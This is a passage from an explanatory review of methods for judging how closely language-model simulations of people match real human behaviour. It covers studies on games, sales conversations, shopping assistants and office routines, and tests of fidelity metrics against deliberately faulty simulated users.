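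In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (November 2026), Na, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a description of people remains useful when the rules of a game change. They used three families of games. In public-goods games, players decide how much of their money to put into a shared fund. In the bargaining games, three players trade assets without knowing how much the others value them. In the money-request games, players choose a number once, under varying payoff rules.

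The procedure keeps the data for building the simulation separate from the data for testing it:

1. A language model reads the record of each participant in the earlier experiments. It scores the person from 0 to 10 on traits from the research literature, but only if the record contains direct evidence for a trait.
2. A second model plays the games with these profiles, and the researchers find out which traits bring its results closest to the human ones.
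3. They fix the choice of traits and simulate games with different rules, then compare the results with what new participants did.

The final comparison covered 250 public-goods games, 48 bargaining games and 2,502 choices in money-request games. In all three families, a profile with only the best trait matched the human distribution more closely than no profile or a general-purpose persona did. Adding all the other available traits brought no clear benefit, and some traits on their own made the match worse. Traits that had helped in the earlier experiments mostly helped under the new rules too.

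This is stronger evidence for the profiles than a fitted match could be, because the predictions could have failed. Some did fail when Na and colleagues used profiles from one family of games to simulate play in another. The improvements were uneven, and some simulations were less accurate than those with no profile. The successes are unlikely to come from memorised results, because the human data became public after the main models' knowledge cut-off dates.

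The new rules were fairly close to the old ones. For each public-goods game, for example, the researchers drew profiles only from earlier games with the same options for communicating, rewarding and punishing. They compared these games by group earnings, scaled so that 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. A group of moderate contributors can earn as much as a mixture of generous players and free riders, so matching group earnings doesn't guarantee matching individual behaviour.

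### What a distance means in each task

The raw Wasserstein distances in the business experiments range from 0.01, a one-percentage-point difference between people's and a model's purchase rates, to 253.59, which is measured in units of production capacity. The table shows how to read results from different tasks.

| Task | Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying after a wait | Wasserstein distance | 0.04 | Purchase rates differ by 4 percentage points |
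| Ordering stock | Wasserstein distance | 35 | Orders have to move by 35 units on average |
| Repeating digits | 1 minus the distance as a share of the range | 0.93 | Scores have to move by about 1.4 digits on average |
| SimBench | Score relative to guessing | 40.8 | The distance is about 59 per cent of that for uniform guessing |

Averaging raw distances across tasks can rank the wrong simulator first. In the stock experiment with two payment schemes, the distance under one scheme was 0.78 for GPT-4 and 2.34 for Llama 3.3 70B. In an experiment on production capacity, it was 42.17 for GPT-4 and 36.75 for Llama. Llama has the better average, 19.5 compared with 21.5, because the capacity experiment involves much larger numbers, with demand varying by up to 450 units compared with 15 in the stock experiment. Dividing each distance by the range of demand reverses the order, with averages of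 0.07 for GPT-4 and 0.12 for Llama.

Dividing by the range still makes the result depend on where the range ends, as with the message counts earlier. If the digit lists had gone up to 100 and the models had still repeated them perfectly, their similarity to people would have fallen from 0.32 to about 0.07. The score of the model that could not repeat any list would have risen from 0.68 to about 0.93.

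Total variation depends on the number of options. If people divide evenly between all the options and a simulator always picks the same one, the distance is 0.5 with two options and 0.9 with ten, although the simulator has the same fault in both cases. SimBench's score doesn't remove this problem entirely, since the distance between guessing and people's choices also depends on the number of options and on how evenly people divide.

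The meaning of an error also depends on how much people vary. An error of 1.4 units is negligible for stock orders that range over hundreds of units, but it is about as large as the typical difference between one person's digit span and the average. Dividing the distance by that of a simulator that always gives the human median can correct for this. On this scale, a perfect match scores 0 and the models that apparently always recalled seven digits score about 1, which shows their lack of variety much more clearly than a similarity of 0.93. The method fails when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because the divisor is then close to zero.

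A developer who only needs to choose between simulators can avoid most of these problems by comparing them separately on each task, using the same human data and the same measure. If one simulator is closer to people on nearly every task, the developer doesn't need a common scale.

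## Errors that overall frequencies conceal

A simulator can get every total right and still behave wrongly in each situation that the totals combine. Suppose the kettle shop's agent approves 100 refunds and refuses another 100 (invented figures), and the shop counts how many customers argue with the decision.

| Decision | Real customers who argue | Simulated customers who argue |
|---|---|---|
| Refund approved | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
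| Refund refused | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Total | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 |

The totals are identical, so every formula gives an overall distance of 0, but the total variation distance within each row is 0.40. If the shop used this simulator to test how its agent handles refusals, it would see only a fifth as many arguments as real customers will start.

### A formal definition

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, defines fidelity for the next thing a customer says. Let *h* be the conversation so far and *s* the customer's state of mind as shown by the next message, such as resisting or considering a purchase. P is the distribution for real customers and Q the one for simulated customers. A simulator is faithful if, for conversations drawn from the real ones:

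Q(*s* | *h*) = P(*s* | *h*)

Conditional fidelity requires the same agreement within each outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the customer eventually paid and 0 if not:

Q(*s* | *h*, *y*) = P(*s* | *h*, *y*)

More generally, Q(*b* | *g*) should match P(*b* | *g*) for any behaviour *b* and any group or situation *g*. The groups might be topics, types of customer, the agent's last action, or speakers of different dialects, whom a simulator may not imitate equally well. A simulator that meets this requirement and has the right mix of groups also gets the overall frequencies right, because each is a weighted average of the group frequencies. The refund table shows that a simulator can get the overall frequencies right without meeting the requirement.

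### Customers who buy and customers who don't

Chen's data are 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly about finding a partner for the customer's adult child. 793 of the conversations resulted in a verified payment. Chen cut those transcripts at the payment so that nothing said afterwards could reveal the outcome.

The test used 374 conversations, about half of them with buyers. At points 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through, a Claude model received the real conversation so far and a profile of the customer, and wrote the next message. A second model rated the real and simulated messages on a scale of 0 (resisting), 1 (exploring), 2 (engaging), 3 (considering) and 4 (deciding). The table shows how much higher the simulated messages scored on average. The tests of the second and third simulators used 200 conversations each.

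| Simulator | Non-buyers | Buyers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.396 | +0.092 | 0.304 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.428 | +0.098 | 0.330 |
| Claude, told that customers may be uninterested | +0.098 | −0.187 | 0.285 |

Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 per cent of the messages tested, while Claude's simulated versions of them resisted in 13.5 per cent. The share that were considering a purchase was 21.9 per cent for the real non-buyers and 40.1 per cent for the simulated ones. One real parent wrote "Busy", where the simulated parent asked how much the service cost.

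Telling Claude that customers may be uninterested moved the average error across both groups from +0.24 to −0.04, so the new version would have passed a check of the overall average. But the gap between the groups hardly changed. Simulated non-buyers were now about right, while simulated buyers were too reluctant. Chen concludes that the model had learned to act uninterested, but not which customers should be uninterested.

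That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because even a perfect simulator would show such a gap. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far, but one has privately decided to pay and the other to give up. The first will score 4 and the second 0. A simulator that knows only the conversation can do no better than produce each reply half the time, for an average of 2. Its average will be 2 points too high for the non-buyer and 2 points too low for the buyer. A simulator that isn't told *y* has Q(*s* | *h*, *y*) = Q(*s* | *h*), so it can satisfy the second equation only if the next message and the outcome are independent given the conversation. The model does lack information. Chen argues otherwise because it sees the same conversation as the customer, but the customer also knows what they have decided.

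A perfect simulator's errors would, however, average zero over a realistic mix of customers. In the full data, 28 per cent of customers paid. When the errors are weighted to match that share, they average about 0.31 for the first Claude simulator and 0.02 for the one with the extra instruction. The first is clearly too keen, and the second may do about as well on average as its information allows. Asking people to read the same conversations and guess the next message would show how much of the remaining gap is avoidable.

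Splitting the results by the sales agent's last action avoids the problem, since the simulator can see the agent's message. After a sales pitch, 45.3 per cent of real customers were considering a purchase, compared with 75.2 per cent of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5 and 4.7 per cent. This is better evidence of a conditional fault, in which simulated customers respond far too favourably to sales pitches.

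The small average error for buyers also hides a change in direction, from +0.20 and +0.28 at the first two points to −0.20 at the last. Simulated buyers were too keen at first and not keen enough when real buyers were about to pay. The share considering a purchase was 12.9 percentage points too high for buyers as well.

Every comparison takes place at a point where the real customer wrote another message and the simulator had to write one too, so the test doesn't measure how often customers walk away, despite the paper's title. The results also come from one company, and a model assigned the states. When a DeepSeek model assigned them instead, on 150 conversations, the gap was similar, at 0.351.

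### A good and a bad shopping assistant

Researchers can create the conditions themselves instead of waiting to see how customers turn out. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) had 897 paid participants shop for clothes and shoes with an AI assistant, producing 4,146 conversations. About 80 per cent of the shopping tasks went to a good assistant and the rest to a bad one, which subtly misread requests, digressed into "fun facts" and had a deliberately weakened product search. The participants didn't know there were two assistants.

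After each conversation, participants reviewed it and reported how they had felt at every turn. They reported frustration in 16 per cent of turns with the bad assistant and 6 per cent with the good one, and satisfaction in 23 and 38 per cent respectively. They also accepted somewhat fewer recommendations from the bad assistant, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers built three simulators from Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which told it to leave if it felt too annoyed. The second was also given three similar human conversations before each message, and the third was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model fine-tuned on the human conversations. Each simulator held 300 conversations with each assistant, and the researchers then ran three checks on it.

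The first check compares distributions of 11 features, including the number of turns and how often shoppers state a preference or reject a product. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves F described earlier, which ranges from 0 to 1. With the good assistant, the simulator that saw examples was closer to people than the prompted simulator was on 9 features, and the fine-tuned simulator was closer than the prompted one on 8. Neither was close on every feature. For the number of turns, the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.622, while two groups of 300 human conversations differed by only 0.033.

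The second check uses a classifier that estimates the probability that a conversation is human. It was 99 per cent accurate, but simulated conversations scored 0.004 on average, which is too low to rank the simulators. Meshi and colleagues learned more by training classifiers on one simulator and testing them on another. A classifier trained to recognise the prompted simulator detected only 4 per cent of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations, while one trained on the fine-tuned simulator detected 96 per cent of the prompted simulator's. So the fine-tuned simulator had lost the most obvious faults but still had others.

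The third check, counterfactual validation, tests conditional fidelity. The researchers rebuilt the two data-based simulators using only conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. A simulator that had only memorised how people talk to a good assistant should fail this test. The table gives each simulator's Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from people who used the bad assistant. The last column shows the ordinary fine-tuned simulator, which had apparently learned from conversations with both assistants.

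| Feature | Prompt only | Examples, good assistant only | Fine-tuned, good assistant only | Fine-tuned, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 | 0.673 |
| Words written | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 | 0.217 |
| Stating a preference | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 | 0.443 |
| Accepting a product | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| Rejecting a product | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.108 |

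Both rebuilt simulators were closer to people than the prompted one on most features. The fine-tuned simulator was closer than the one given examples on 8 of 11 features, although the paper's text reverses the two. In the reverse test, a simulator given examples only from the bad assistant was closer to people than the prompted one on 9 of 11 features when tested with the good assistant.

In the last two columns, the simulator trained without data from the bad assistant was closer to people on 8 features than the one apparently trained with it, and further away on only one. This is odd, because leaving out that data is unlikely to have helped. Results probably vary a good deal between training runs, in which case modest differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better.

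A small distance in the new condition also doesn't prove that a simulator has adapted. Suppose people accept a product in 60 per cent of conversations with the good assistant and 54 per cent with the bad one. A simulator that always accepts 54 per cent of the time will match people's acceptance rate exactly with the bad assistant without reacting to it at all. The test must therefore also compare how people and the simulator change between conditions. Meshi and colleagues report that both data-based simulators changed in the same direction as people, with more frustration, more requests for clarification and fewer acceptances. In *ConvApparel*, a summary for Google Research, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe the prompted simulator as still unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant.

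The evidence on frustration is weaker than the rest because a language model judged it from the transcripts. The model's ratings of the human conversations correlated at only 0.17 with what participants had reported, and they exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. Human readers' ratings were no better, with a correlation of 0.12. The simulators may therefore have learned to sound frustrated when a reader would expect it, which doesn't quite match when people are frustrated. Other researchers score the reaction to an agent's mistakes as a separate feature.

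### Individual days in an office

Averaging over people can hide errors, just as averaging over situations can. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 43 hours of video filmed in a shared office over a working week. The video shows 55 people, but the analysis covers the five who were there on most days. Annotators labelled what each person was doing with six activity categories, including using a computer, talking and eating.

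The researchers then simulated the same five people with Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using six methods. In four of them, the language model chose the next activity, given different amounts of information about the person. The "statistics" method drew the next activity from that person's recorded frequencies, based on the time of day and the previous activity. The sixth method combined the two approaches. The table shows averages over the three models.

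| Method | JS for time spent on each activity | Activity switches per day, compared with real days | Variation between one person's days (JS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and pronouns only | 0.21 | −13.0 | 0.058 |
| Persona written by the person | 0.24 | −10.8 | 0.043 |
| Persona inferred from the recordings | 0.19 | −15.0 | 0.064 |
| Persona and two real days as examples | 0.22 | −13.4 | 0.044 |
| Statistics | 0.010 | +38.0 | 0.018 |
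| Statistics and language model | 0.010 | +32.3 | 0.026 |
| Real days | – | 26.7 switches in total | 0.097 |

The two methods with statistics reproduce how people divide their time almost perfectly, but their simulated people change activity more than twice as often as real ones, and each day is much like the last. These two faults may be connected, because a day made of 65 short activities drawn from the same frequencies will usually be closer to the average than a day made of 28. JS is also low partly because the frequencies came from the same days used for the comparison. When the researchers left out the day being tested, JS for the statistics method rose to 0.071, still far below the 0.28 to 0.30 of the methods without statistics.

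Cheng and colleagues calculated each distance in two ways. For the individual distance, they compared each real person with their simulated counterpart and averaged the five results. For the population distance, they averaged the five real people and the five simulated ones separately, then compared the two averages. The population distance was smaller on all 13 distributional metrics.

| Metric | Individual JS | Population JS |
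|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each activity | 0.148 | 0.128 |
| Next activity, given the current one | 0.258 | 0.189 |
| Sequences of four activities | 0.634 | 0.520 |

The researchers take this as a sign that population figures may understate errors about individuals. The direction of the difference isn't a discovery, though, because JS is jointly convex. For any weights *w* that add up to 1:

JS(Σ *w*ᵢPᵢ, Σ *w*ᵢQᵢ) ≤ Σ *w*ᵢ JS(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

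Here Pᵢ is the real distribution for person *i* and Qᵢ is the simulated one. The left side is the population distance, and the right side is the average individual distance. In the guessing problem from earlier, JS measures how much one observation reveals about whether it is real or simulated. On the right side, the observer also knows whose day it comes from. Removing that knowledge can't make guessing easier, so the left side can't be larger. The same is true for total variation and KL. Cheng and colleagues gave all five people equal weight on both sides, so the population distance had to be smaller or equal, whatever the simulators did. In the test with left-out days, it was smaller in 76 of 78 cases. The two exceptions probably occurred because people were absent on some days, so the weights no longer matched.

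Only the size of the difference is informative. In the refund example, the average distance within groups is above zero but the overall distance is zero, so the errors cancel out. In the office, between 71 and 86 per cent of the individual distance remained after averaging, so most of the error was common to all five people, such as everybody spending too long on the same activity. A smaller part came from errors that differed from person to person.

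Even that smaller part is probably an overestimate, because an individual's distribution uses about four days of data, while the population's uses five times as much. Six activities allow 750 sequences of four, but one person's data contain only about 100 such sequences. Chance alone would make the individual distance large, and averaging over five people would reduce it.

### Cooperation in groups and between partners

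People and models can also produce similar totals while following different rules. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated an earlier human experiment with nine open-weight models. In its main version, each of 625 players had four neighbours on a grid and chose in every round whether to cooperate. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything.

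Llama 4 came closest to the human results. Its cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as people's did. Its overall cooperation rate was only a rough match, at 29.1 per cent compared with 36.8 per cent for people. Cooperation also varied much less between simulated players than between people, with standard deviations of 0.069 and 0.170 respectively.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared Llama 4 with hypothetical players who all cooperate at random, at the average human rate. On a second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, Llama 4's cooperation rates were further from people's (a Wasserstein distance of 0.091) than the random players' were (0.074). This is a low standard because the random players all have the same probability of cooperating, though they did have the advantage of an average taken from the human data.

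The clearest mismatch was in how players reacted to their neighbours. The researchers calculated the chance of cooperating for each number of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round, separately for players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected. On the grid, Llama 4's chances differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points after cooperating and 22 after defecting. Replacing a fifth of the players with random ones added some of the missing variety and reduced these errors to 25 and 17 points, but it did not reproduce the rule people followed.

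Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested a simpler condition, whether players keep the same partner. In the human data, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed, presumably because a stranger is less likely to return the cooperation. Most of the five small models tested didn't show this difference. Qwen 2.5 7B always cooperated, while Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more with changing partners. Gemma 7B had the largest drop, from 93 per cent with a fixed partner to 88 per cent with changing partners.

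Phi is a real example of the swap in the refund table. It cooperated 28 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 50 per cent with changing partners. Its average across the two conditions, 39 per cent, is close to the human figure of 42.3 per cent, but changing partners had the opposite effect on Phi to the one it had on humans.

This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the models were small and old by October 2026 standards and each played only one 100-round game per condition. Chance could easily explain Gemma's 5 points. It is better evidence about the method, because a researcher who pooled the two conditions would have picked Phi as the most human-like of the five.

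### Relations between traits

Checking one trait at a time can miss errors in how traits go together. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave 473 people two personality questionnaires and two tests of cognitive reflection, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. Simulated people with assigned traits then took the same tests, in seven runs with four models.

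The simulated questionnaire scores had fairly realistic distributions, but in all four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, enjoyment of thinking and openness to experience were too strongly correlated. The correlation is 0.29 in people and was about 0.47 to 0.58 in the simulations. Comparing the distribution of each score separately would not have revealed this error.

The problem was larger in the reflection tests. People's scores on the two tests correlate at 0.36, but the correlation was between 0.88 and 0.97 in the runs with Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, as if a simulated person were either good or bad at all such questions. No correlation could be calculated for the Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs because every simulated person got full marks. These score distributions were also wrong, so checking them separately would have caught part of the fault. On one of the tests, however,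 Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting wrong answer 33.3 per cent of the time, the same as people after a correction for familiar questions. All of those answers came from half of its simulated people, and the other half made no mistakes.

Most relations did survive. Of the 16 correlations that people clearly showed, the three runs with varied reflection scores preserved between 10 and 13.

### What finer conditions cost

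Dividing the human data by condition leaves fewer people in each group, which makes chance differences larger. With four kinds of reaction and 100 people in each sample, the earlier formula gives an average JS of 0.0075 by chance. If the shop divides the same customers equally between five situations, each sample has only 20 people and the average JS by chance rises to 0.0375. To bring it back to 0.0075, the shop needs 500 real customers, 100 per situation. If it also separates four types of customer, it has 20 groups and needs 2,000.

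The shortage already affects these studies. Chen had only 19 messages for the comparison after the sales agent's small talk. Meshi and colleagues had so few conversations with the bad assistant that they didn't fine-tune a simulator on them alone.

Many small comparisons also produce false alarms. If the shop tests 20 groups at the usual 5 per cent level, it should expect one to look wrong even with a perfect simulator. The shop is better off choosing a few conditions in advance, such as whether the agent has just refused a refund, and collecting enough human conversations for each. The human–human baseline has to come from the same groups. A baseline from all customers together will be too small, so every simulator will look worse than it is.

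## Testing the metrics with planted faults

A low fidelity score can mean that either the simulator or the metric is poor, and researchers normally can't tell which. To test the metric, they can plant a known fault in a simulator and check whether the simulator's score drops.

The method comes from research on text metrics. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) has 34 templates for damaging a text in one respect, such as dropping common words to make it less fluent. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested MAUVE, the clustering metric described earlier, by replacing ten consecutive word fragments in each text with random ones. Damage at the end of the texts cut the score by 99.4 per cent, but the same damage at the start cut it by only 1.3 per cent. MAUVE represented each text by GPT-2's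 internal state at the last word fragment, which mostly reflects the words just before it. With RoBERTa in place of GPT-2, the score fell by about 96 per cent in both cases.

Metrics for other kinds of generated data have done no better. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) put a dozen measures of precision and recall through simple checks on artificial data, such as removing nine of ten clusters, and every measure failed many of the checks.

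### Replaying real work with a faulty user

In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues at UCLA and Arena, which ranks AI agents based on real people's work with them, applied the method to user simulators. They changed the simulator's instructions and ran a new conversation rather than editing a finished one, because the agent would have replied differently to an edited message.

The tests use real sessions in which a person and an agent produced something, such as a web app or a game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a session and writes a profile of the user, covering their goal, requirements, style and reasons for stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra then simulates this user in a session with a new agent. The simulated session opens with the real user's first message. After that, the simulator receives the conversation, the agent's files and summaries of any tool errors, and either gives feedback or stops. It can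 send at most 30 messages. Each session runs twice with the same agent, once with a normal simulator and once with a faulty one.

| Fault | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises it more warmly |
| Inherited grudge | Stays dissatisfied, because the profile treats annoyance with the original agent as a character trait |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing parts |
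| Premature stop | Sends at most half as many messages as the real user, and never more than 15 |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages |
| Changed goal | Wants something slightly different, such as a case analysis instead of a court petition |
| Lost requirements | Has a profile without firm requirements, although the first message may still state some |
| Changed style | Writes formally, bureaucratically or in terse lower case, unlike the real user |
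| Debugging | Diagnoses problems and suggests fixes that are the agent's job |
| Changed language | Switches to Chinese if the real user wrote in English, and to English otherwise |

Some of these faults come from earlier research and others from the researchers' own reading of simulated sessions. The researchers included the changed language because any metric should detect it. Front-loading, or giving information before the agent asks for it, is certainly realistic. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) found that it was the main way simulated customers broke their instructions. It hardly affected whether the agent succeeded, but successful agents made about one fewer tool call per task.

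### When a fault counts as detected

For each pair of replays, the researchers subtract the faulty replay's score from the normal one's. A metric detects the fault if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference lies entirely above zero.

Population measures are computed from many sessions at once. The researchers draw 100 sessions, score the normal and faulty versions as two populations, and repeat this 200 times. The metric detects the fault if the 2.5th percentile of the differences is above zero, so the normal population must score better in at least about 195 of the 200 draws. A suite (a set of metrics) counts as detecting a fault if any of its metrics detects it.

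Filtering out bad simulations is harder because the developer has no matching normal version to compare with. To test how well the metrics do this, the researchers replaced 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the sessions in a normal population with faulty ones. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen normal population scores higher than a randomly chosen one containing faulty sessions. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the faulty population tends to score higher.

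### Four population measures

Zhou and colleagues also built their own suite. Its population score is the average of four measures, each with a maximum of 100.

Action overlap compares the kinds of message that users send after the first one, such as reporting a bug, adding a task or telling the agent to proceed:

Action overlap = 100 Σ min(*p*, *q*)

Here *p* is the share of a kind of message among real users and *q* is its share among simulated ones. The score equals 100 × (1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance. The simulator in the earlier example with complaints and praise had a TV of 0.35, so it would score 65.

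Interaction dynamics uses five statistics: words per message, messages per session, variety of vocabulary, the share of messages with a question and the share with computer code. For each one, *r* is the simulated value divided by the real value:

Interaction dynamics = (100/5) Σ min(*r*, 1/*r*)

A simulator that writes twice as many words as people gets 50 for that statistic, and so does one that writes half as many.

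Reaction to errors looks at the user's next message after the agent has run into an error such as a crash. A model labels messages as negative, positive or neither, and the measure ignores those that are neither. Δ is the increase in negative messages after an error:

Δ = Pr(negative | error) − Pr(negative | no error)

Reaction to errors = 100 × (1 − |Δ_sim − Δ_real| / 2)

This test of conditional fidelity is lenient. If errors make real users' messages 20 percentage points more likely to be negative, a simulator that ignores errors completely still scores 90.

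The fourth measure checks who supplies the information. A model lists the requirements, decisions, diagnoses and other key points in each conversation and notes whether the user or the agent contributed them. If *u* is the user's share:

ρ = [*u*_sim / (1 − *u*_sim)] / [*u*_real / (1 − *u*_real)]

Information supply = 100 × min(ρ, 1/ρ)

If real users supply 40 per cent of the points and simulated users 60 per cent, ρ is 2.25 and the score is 44.

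Only action overlap compares two whole distributions. Interaction dynamics compares only averages and rates.

The suite has four more measures. One ranks agents by how often simulated users accept their work instead of correcting or rejecting it, and compares this ranking with one from real users. The other three compare each replay with its original session to check whether the simulated user kept the goal, the requirements, and the real user's style and standards.

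### What the suites detected

The researchers compared their suite with four existing ones:

- Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, rate how closely simulated messages resemble real ones in maths tutoring and document writing.
- Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, check whether simulated customers of shopping and education services are consistent with their own instructions.
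- Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, check whether simulated programmers make the same requests as the original users.
- Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compare features such as politeness in customer service, using word lists and text patterns.

The last of these, Sim2Real, detected none of the ten faults. The table shows the results for the others. The third column counts only the four population measures in the new suite.

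| Fault | New suite | Its population measures | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Inherited grudge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval of broken work | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Premature stop | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Front-loading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed goal | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Lost requirements | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
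| Changed style | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Debugging | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed language | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The population measures alone would have detected only three faults. Some misses are unavoidable. For example, a changed goal can leave the mix of bug reports and new requests the same.

### How stopping early made the totals look human

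Premature stopping is a fault in the behaviour of the whole population, so the population measures should have penalised it. Instead, the faulty simulator scored 7.7 points higher on the average of the four measures and 18 points higher on action overlap, where it came out ahead in practically every draw.

This happened because the normal simulator talked for too long. Suppose real users send 10 messages and normal simulated users send 30, which gives a session-length score of 33. If the faulty simulated users stop after 5 messages, the score rises to 50, even though they leave halfway through the job. Zhou and colleagues found that the shorter sessions also had a more human mix of messages.

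In a sense the measures were right, because the totals in the replay with the planted fault were closer to those of real people than the normal replay's were. Two faults had partly cancelled each other out, as excess repetition and missing friction did in CoCoEval's overall ratings. The detection rule depends on the normal replay being the more human of the two, which was not true of these totals.

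SWE-Together detected the fault easily because it measures what share of the original user's requests the simulated user made. This share was 17.5 percentage points lower when sessions ended early. A population measure might also detect the fault if it counted how often users leave before the agent has met their requirements.

### When only some users approve broken work

The population measures detected the fault of approving broken work when every simulated user had it. The table shows the results when only some of them had it. The last row is SimulatorArena's rating of writing style, the best of its metrics at detecting this fault.

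| AUROC | 10% faulty | 25% faulty | 50% faulty | 100% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action overlap | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Interaction dynamics | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Reaction to errors | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Information supply | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Average of the four | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| SimulatorArena: writing style | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

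Action overlap separated the populations perfectly when all sessions were faulty, but when up to half were faulty, it usually scored the mixed population as more human than the normal one. The paper doesn't explain this. Most likely, the normal simulator was too critical, so adding some undemanding users made the mix more realistic. Suppose 30 per cent of real users' messages tell the agent to proceed, compared with 10 per cent of the normal simulator's and 70 per cent of the faulty one's (invented figures). If all other messages count as a single kind, the overlap changes as follows.

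| Faulty sessions | Messages telling the agent to proceed | Action overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80 |
| 10% | 16% | 86 |
| 25% | 25% | 95 |
| 50% | 40% | 90 |
| 100% | 70% | 60 |

The best score goes to a population in which a quarter of the users approve anything. This is a serious weakness, because a developer is more likely to have a simulator that sometimes accepts bad work than one that always does.

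Reaction to errors did even worse in one respect, because it scored users who approve broken work better than the normal simulator at every level, although it is the measure that should penalize them most. This may be because the simulator sees summaries of tool errors, which many real users never notice. The normal simulator may therefore complain about errors too often, while a simulator that overlooks them comes closer to the human figure.

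Averaging the four measures made the fault harder to see. When every session was faulty, action overlap fell by 10.6 points and information supply by 4.2, but reaction to errors rose by 6.7 and interaction dynamics by 2.1. The average fell by only 1.5 points, well within the variation between draws. Developers should therefore look at each measure separately.

A more direct way to test how simulated users react to mistakes is to control the mistakes. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) takes recorded coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done, and replays each one with an agent that repeats the mistake and another that avoids it. If the simulator is faithful, the agent that avoids the mistake should get a better success score after accounting for the burden on the user. This method plants the fault in the agent and tests the simulator rather than the metric.

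### Judging one session at a time

A metric that detects a fault on average may still fail to identify individual faulty sessions. The researchers pooled 2,636 replays with the five faults in the lower half of the first table, from the changed goal to the changed language. The best measure in any suite, their own score for style and standards, distinguished these replays from normal ones with an AUROC of only 0.62. A threshold strict enough to reject 95 per cent of the faulty replays would also reject 90 per cent of the normal ones.

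The same measure did much better at separating faulty replays from real sessions, with an AUROC of 0.90, and kept 68 per cent of the real sessions at the same strictness. But every faulty replay is also simulated, and the measure could barely separate faulty simulations from normal ones, so most of this success probably comes from detecting simulations in general rather than the planted faults.

People found the task hard too. Raters who were shown a normal and a faulty replay picked the faulty one 56 per cent of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. They scored 50 per cent on front-loading, no better than guessing, and only 68 per cent even on the changed language. This supports the argument that people reading single conversations miss a lot. It could also mean that some of the planted faults hardly changed the conversation. For example, if a user stated every requirement in the first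 message, deleting those requirements from the profile may make little difference, and a metric that showed no change would be right.

The suites can also differ on what counts as a fault. In one normal replay, the real and simulated users both wanted a YouTube channel made with free AI tools, but the real user chose alternate history as the topic and the simulated one chose digital mysteries. VISTA and SWE-Together gave full marks for keeping the goal, while the new suite recorded a major change of goal. That result is debatable, because the real user started with no topic in mind, picked one during the conversation, and might have picked another if a different agent had made different suggestions.

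### Is ten out of ten a fair result?

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same researchers chose the faults and built the winning suite, which they designed after seeing what existing suites had missed. Several faults closely match one of the suite's measures. For example, the lost requirements fault matches the score for keeping requirements. A stricter test would use more than one model as the simulator, and faults chosen by someone else after the suite was finished.

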